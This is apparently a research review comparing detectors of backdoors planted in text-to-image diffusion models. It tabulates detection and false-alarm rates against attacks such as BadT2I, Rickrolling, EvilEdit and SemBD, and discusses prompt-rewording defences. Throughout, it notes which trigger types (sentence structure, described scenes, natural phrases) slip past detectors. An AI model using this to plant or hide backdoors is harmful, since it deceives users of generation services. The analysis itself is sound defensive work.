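Suppose 100 prompts in a million contain a zero-width trigger. At the rates in the table, NaviT2I would flag 96 of them, along with about 97,600 clean prompts. Only about one in a thousand flagged prompts would contain the trigger, and a service that blocked every flagged prompt would refuse almost a tenth of clean ones. The frequency is made up, but most triggers are probably at least this rare unless an attacker is putting them into prompts.

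NaviT2I raises false alarms because it flags any prompt that scores more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. If clean prompts' scores followed a normal distribution, it would flag 11.5% of them. With a higher threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more triggers.

The false alarm rate on an untouched model can also be misleading, because a tampered model may respond abnormally to clean prompts too. In another test, where the target was a single object, Chen and colleagues reported accuracy as well as the detection rate. For the sentence-structure attack, T2IShield-FTT flagged 99% of triggered prompts but was only 54% accurate. If half of the test prompts were clean, it must have flagged about 91% of those as well. NaviT2I flagged 77% of triggered prompts and, by the same calculation, about 84% of clean ones.

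NaviT2I's 82.95% for sentence-structure triggers in the main table may therefore reflect little real detection. Li, Li and colleagues found the same weakness using AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. NaviT2I scored 54.9% against these triggers, compared with 50% for guessing.

T2IShield-CDA scored 5.5% in that test, much worse than guessing. It consistently rated the triggered prompts as *less* suspicious than the clean ones, so the attention maps did contain a strong signal, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector was designed to find. A defender who didn't know the attack couldn't know to reverse the scores.

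### Newer detectors and their false alarms

*BlackMirror* reports false alarms for each tampered model separately. In each cell of the next table, the first number is the percentage of triggered prompts flagged, and the number in brackets is the percentage of clean prompts flagged. The results for NaviT2I and BlackMirror come from the same test. The GrainPS results come from Xu and colleagues, and its false alarm rates are calculated from their results.

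| Attack and target | NaviT2I | BlackMirror | GrainPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object | 80.0 (4.0) | 90.0 (14.3) | – |
| BadT2I, patch | 92.0 (6.0) | 96.0 (16.0) | – |
| BadT2I, style | 84.0 (6.0) | 96.0 (28.0) | – |
| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | 94.0 (10.0) | 100 (4.0) | 94.5 (0.9) |
| Rickrolling, style | 86.0 (8.0) | 100 (20.0) | – |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | 88.0 (14.0) | 100 (28.1) | 92.0 (5.7) |
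| Personalization, object | 92.0 (8.2) | 95.7 (0.0) | 86.9 (8.6) |
| EvilEdit, object | 62.0 (18.0) | 85.7 (10.3) | 90.6 (17.3) |

EvilEdit was the hardest of these attacks for NaviT2I, though the detector did much better here than the 22% that Chen and colleagues measured. BlackMirror caught more of EvilEdit's prompts with fewer false alarms. This makes sense because BlackMirror compares the picture with the prompt, so it can spot a zebra that the prompt didn't ask for even when the trigger is a common phrase.

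The text of the BlackMirror paper gives false alarm rates below 5% for object attacks, but its table gives 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit. The tests may also have been too small for minor differences in the table to mean much. The paper describes 200 prompts, half of them clean, for each pair of original and target objects. With 100 clean prompts, every rate would be a whole-number percentage, but one is 10.34%, which would fit 3 false alarms out of 29 clean prompts.

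GrainPS had its highest false alarm rate on the EvilEdit models. Xu and colleagues trained six models per attack with different triggers and targets, so their results cover more than one phrase, but they report only averages. GrainPS was far better than T2IShield and UFID at detecting object swaps. In their test, UFID caught 3% of the triggered prompts for EvilEdit and 7% for the personalization attack.

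The papers on SET and NDDL report accuracy, the percentage of all prompts classified correctly. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, guessing gives 50%.

| Attack | SET | NaviT2I, same test | NDDL | NaviT2I, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 99.3 | 93.1 | 99.0 | 96.3 |
| Rickrolling | 97.9 | 88.2 | 98.2 | 88.0 |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.9 | 93.2 | – | – |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 65.1 | 61.2 | 98.5 | 94.8 |
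| MasqLoRA, "cool car" | – | – | 98.2 | 91.3 |
| Sentence structure | 64.9 | 52.1 | – | – |
| STEBA, "A Object:" | – | – | 96.8 | 79.8 |

SET's main achievement is an AUROC of 92.9% for sentence-structure triggers, where the best earlier detector reached 78.3%. But its accuracy on them was only 64.9%. SET usually scored triggered prompts higher than clean ones, but the boundary it learned from clean prompts was in the wrong place. Defenders need that boundary to classify prompts, and they can't easily correct it if they have never seen a triggered prompt.

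The EvilEdit test in the SET paper is also flawed. Its triggered prompts all mention a cat, but its clean prompts are random MS-COCO captions, so a detector could score well by responding to cats rather than to the backdoor. Zhai, Li and colleagues avoided this by using captions with "cat" for both groups.

NDDL has the best figures, but they come from a test in which older detectors also did surprisingly well. T2IShield's accuracy against EvilEdit was 85.3% in that test, whereas its two versions scored between 42% and 51% in the NaviT2I and SET papers. Li, Liu and colleagues tested NDDL on real users' prompts from DiffusionDB, while the other two teams used MS-COCO captions. That may explain some of the gap, but nobody has tested it.

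In the main results of Li, Liu and colleagues, accuracy and AUROC never differ by more than 1.1 percentage points for any detector or attack. The NaviT2I paper, by contrast, reports an AUROC of 99.9% alongside an accuracy of 91.2%. Li, Liu and colleagues may have computed AUROC from the detectors' yes-or-no decisions rather than their scores. If so, their AUROC figures can't be compared with those in other papers.

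Several detectors have trouble with newer models. T2IShield can't run on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different kind of denoising network, and UFID did no better than guessing on it. NaviT2I's AUROC on that model was 99.9% when Rickrolling replaced the whole picture, but 82.8% when it changed the style. NDDL detected Rickrolling there with 91.2% accuracy.

### Are rare triggers easier to catch?

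NaviT2I is likely to catch a meaningless token such as a zero-width space. Removing the token should hardly change the prompt's meaning, so the denominator of $V_k$ is small. If removing it also switches off a backdoor, the numerator is large. A word such as "cat" has a large effect in a clean model too, so a backdoor attached to it stands out less.

A fair test of the claim changes the trigger but keeps the attack and the target the same. Zhai, Li and colleagues made two comparisons that nearly meet this standard, and a third that keeps the attack but changes the target. The table gives AUROC in percent.

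| Attack and target | Trigger | T2IShield-FTT | T2IShield-CDA | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, patch | Zero-width space | 51.2 | 62.1 | 47.6 | 97.0 |
| BadT2I, patch | "I like this photo." | 48.7 | 70.7 | 62.4 | 89.7 |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | "mignneko" | 85.0 | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | "kitty" | 84.8 | 92.6 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| Rickrolling, whole picture | Look-alike letter | 95.4 | 94.1 | 72.9 | 99.9 |
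| Rickrolling, style | Look-alike letter | 50.3 | 80.2 | 69.1 | 99.8 |

NaviT2I did better against the rarer trigger in both comparisons, but for VillanDiffusion the difference was only one percentage point. The larger difference, for BadT2I, could have causes other than rarity. The trigger sentence contains several tokens, so its effect may be spread over them. With the sentence as the trigger, the backdoor also went off on 7% of clean prompts, compared with none for the zero-width space. If NaviT2I flagged some of those prompts, the test would have counted correct warnings as false alarms.

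The results for T2IShield-CDA and UFID depended on the attack. Both detected BadT2I's everyday sentence more easily than its invisible character, but detected "kitty" less easily than "mignneko".

Li, Liu and colleagues' results don't support the claim either. In their test, NaviT2I was more accurate against "beautiful cat" (94.8%) and "cool car" (91.3%) than against Rickrolling's Cyrillic "o" (88.0%). These attacks differ in more than their triggers, but so do the attacks in Chen and colleagues' comparison, which seemed to support the claim.

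There is some evidence that NaviT2I catches a single meaningless token more easily, but little evidence that detectors in general do.

### The target and the method matter too

How well T2IShield detects a backdoor often depends more on the target than on the trigger. Both Rickrolling attacks in the table above use look-alike letters as triggers and change the text encoder. T2IShield-FTT scored 95.4% when the backdoor replaced the whole picture but was no better than guessing when the backdoor changed only the style.

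Chen and colleagues found an even larger effect with SemBD. Its usual target is a scene with several objects, and T2IShield-CDA flagged only 2% of triggered prompts. When they replaced that target with a single object, T2IShield-CDA flagged 98%, and T2IShield-FTT's rate rose from 25.8% to 100%. The trigger was still a described scene, so its rarity can't explain these changes. The accuracy figures imply that the two versions of T2IShield also flagged about 22% and 39% of clean prompts, again assuming equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, but detection was still far better than with the usual target.

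NaviT2I was less sensitive to the target. Its detection rate for SemBD rose from 12% to 34%, while UFID's fell from 20% to 16%. A detector that looks for one influential token should have difficulty detecting a trigger made of a subject, an action, an object and a setting, whatever the target is.

Another possible explanation is the method of planting the backdoor. EvilEdit and SemBD, the two attacks that NaviT2I flagged least often in Chen and colleagues' test, both edit only the key and value projections. Like EvilEdit, the personalization attack replaces one object with another, but NaviT2I flagged all of its prompts. So the target can't explain the gap between these two attacks, though the trigger or the method could.

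An experiment could separate them by using EvilEdit to plant two backdoors that both produce a zebra, one triggered by "cf cat" and the other by "beautiful cat". If NaviT2I detected the first much more often, the difference would come from the trigger. This test would be easy to run because EvilEdit already works with both kinds of trigger.

### Emotion words, brands and biases

None of these six papers uses an emotion trigger in its main tests, so their detection rates can't be applied to emotion triggers. Wei and colleagues' check of CLIP scores for EmoBooth didn't separate triggered from clean prompts, but it was much simpler than the detectors in those papers.

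Zhai, Li and colleagues came closest to testing an emotion trigger when they tried using a style of writing as the trigger. They rewrote captions in the style of the Bible and trained BadT2I to respond to that style. The backdoor worked only 28.5% of the time and also activated on 16.3% of clean prompts. They considered the attack a failure and reported no detection score for it, so the experiment doesn't show how NaviT2I would handle a working emotion trigger.

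If a single word such as "doleful" switched the whole picture to something violent, NaviT2I might detect the word's outsized effect, and BlackMirror should detect the change if the dog was missing from the picture. A matched target would be harder for BlackMirror to detect, because the picture would still show the dog. A clean model's pictures also change in response to "sad", so false alarms would be a particular concern, and testers would need clean prompts with emotion words as well as neutral ones.

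The main tests also leave out the brand and bias backdoors. BlackMirror looks for objects, patches and styles that persist when the prompt changes, so it might catch a Starbucks logo. It seems less likely to catch a change in a doctor's skin color, since the prompt doesn't mention skin color and the list of objects stays the same. *BlackMirror* argues that natural biases usually disappear when the prompt changes a little, but a clean model can also have persistent biases, which the detector could mistake for a backdoor.

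### Cleaning and rewording prompts

A service can also try to disable triggers without detecting them, by changing every prompt before it reaches the model. The simplest methods delete invisible characters or replace look-alike letters.

Other defences reword the prompt. *BlackMirror* describes one called TPD, which swaps in synonyms and edits characters to weaken a possible trigger. A service could also compare the pictures from the original and reworded prompts, and treat a large difference as a sign of a backdoor. Li, Li and colleagues note that such methods often work less well as triggers become more natural and more closely tied to the prompt's meaning.

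Earlier experiments on the attacks fit this. Rewording a prompt should often disable the sentence-structure backdoor, because small changes to a sentence stopped it in sample pictures. Rewording should do little against SemBD, whose trigger is the prompt's meaning, because a good rewording keeps that meaning. Replacing "doleful" with "sorrowful" may not help against EmoBooth either. The outcome is less certain for "beautiful cat", because nobody has reported how often "lovely cat" activates the backdoor.

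Rewording can also spoil ordinary requests, as ONION did when it deleted words that users wanted. A more careful defence would change only the suspected trigger words, which GrainPS and NDDL can both identify. When Xu and colleagues tested how well detectors locate EvilEdit's triggers, GrainPS scored 83.6% and T2IShield scored zero on F1, a measure that penalises both missed triggers and false alarms.

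NDDL replaces each word in turn with one with little meaning and measures how much the suspicion score falls. Li, Liu and colleagues counted how often NDDL identified every token of the trigger.

| Trigger | NDDL (%) | NaviT2I (%) | T2IShield (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token (BadT2I) | 98.8 | 96.8 | 86.8 |
| Several tokens (MasqLoRA) | 98.5 | 96.8 | 81.3 |
| Special character (Rickrolling) | 96.0 | 93.3 | 89.2 |
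| Whole sentence (BadT2I) | 89.2 | 81.5 | 73.8 |

All three methods did worst on the whole-sentence trigger. A longer trigger gives them more chances to miss a token, so they may have detected the sentence without finding every token in it. A service may not need to find every token, since removing "cool" from "cool car" could be enough to restore an ordinary car. If the trigger is a described scene, removing the cat or the butterfly might also prevent the target from appearing, but the user would no longer get the picture they asked for.
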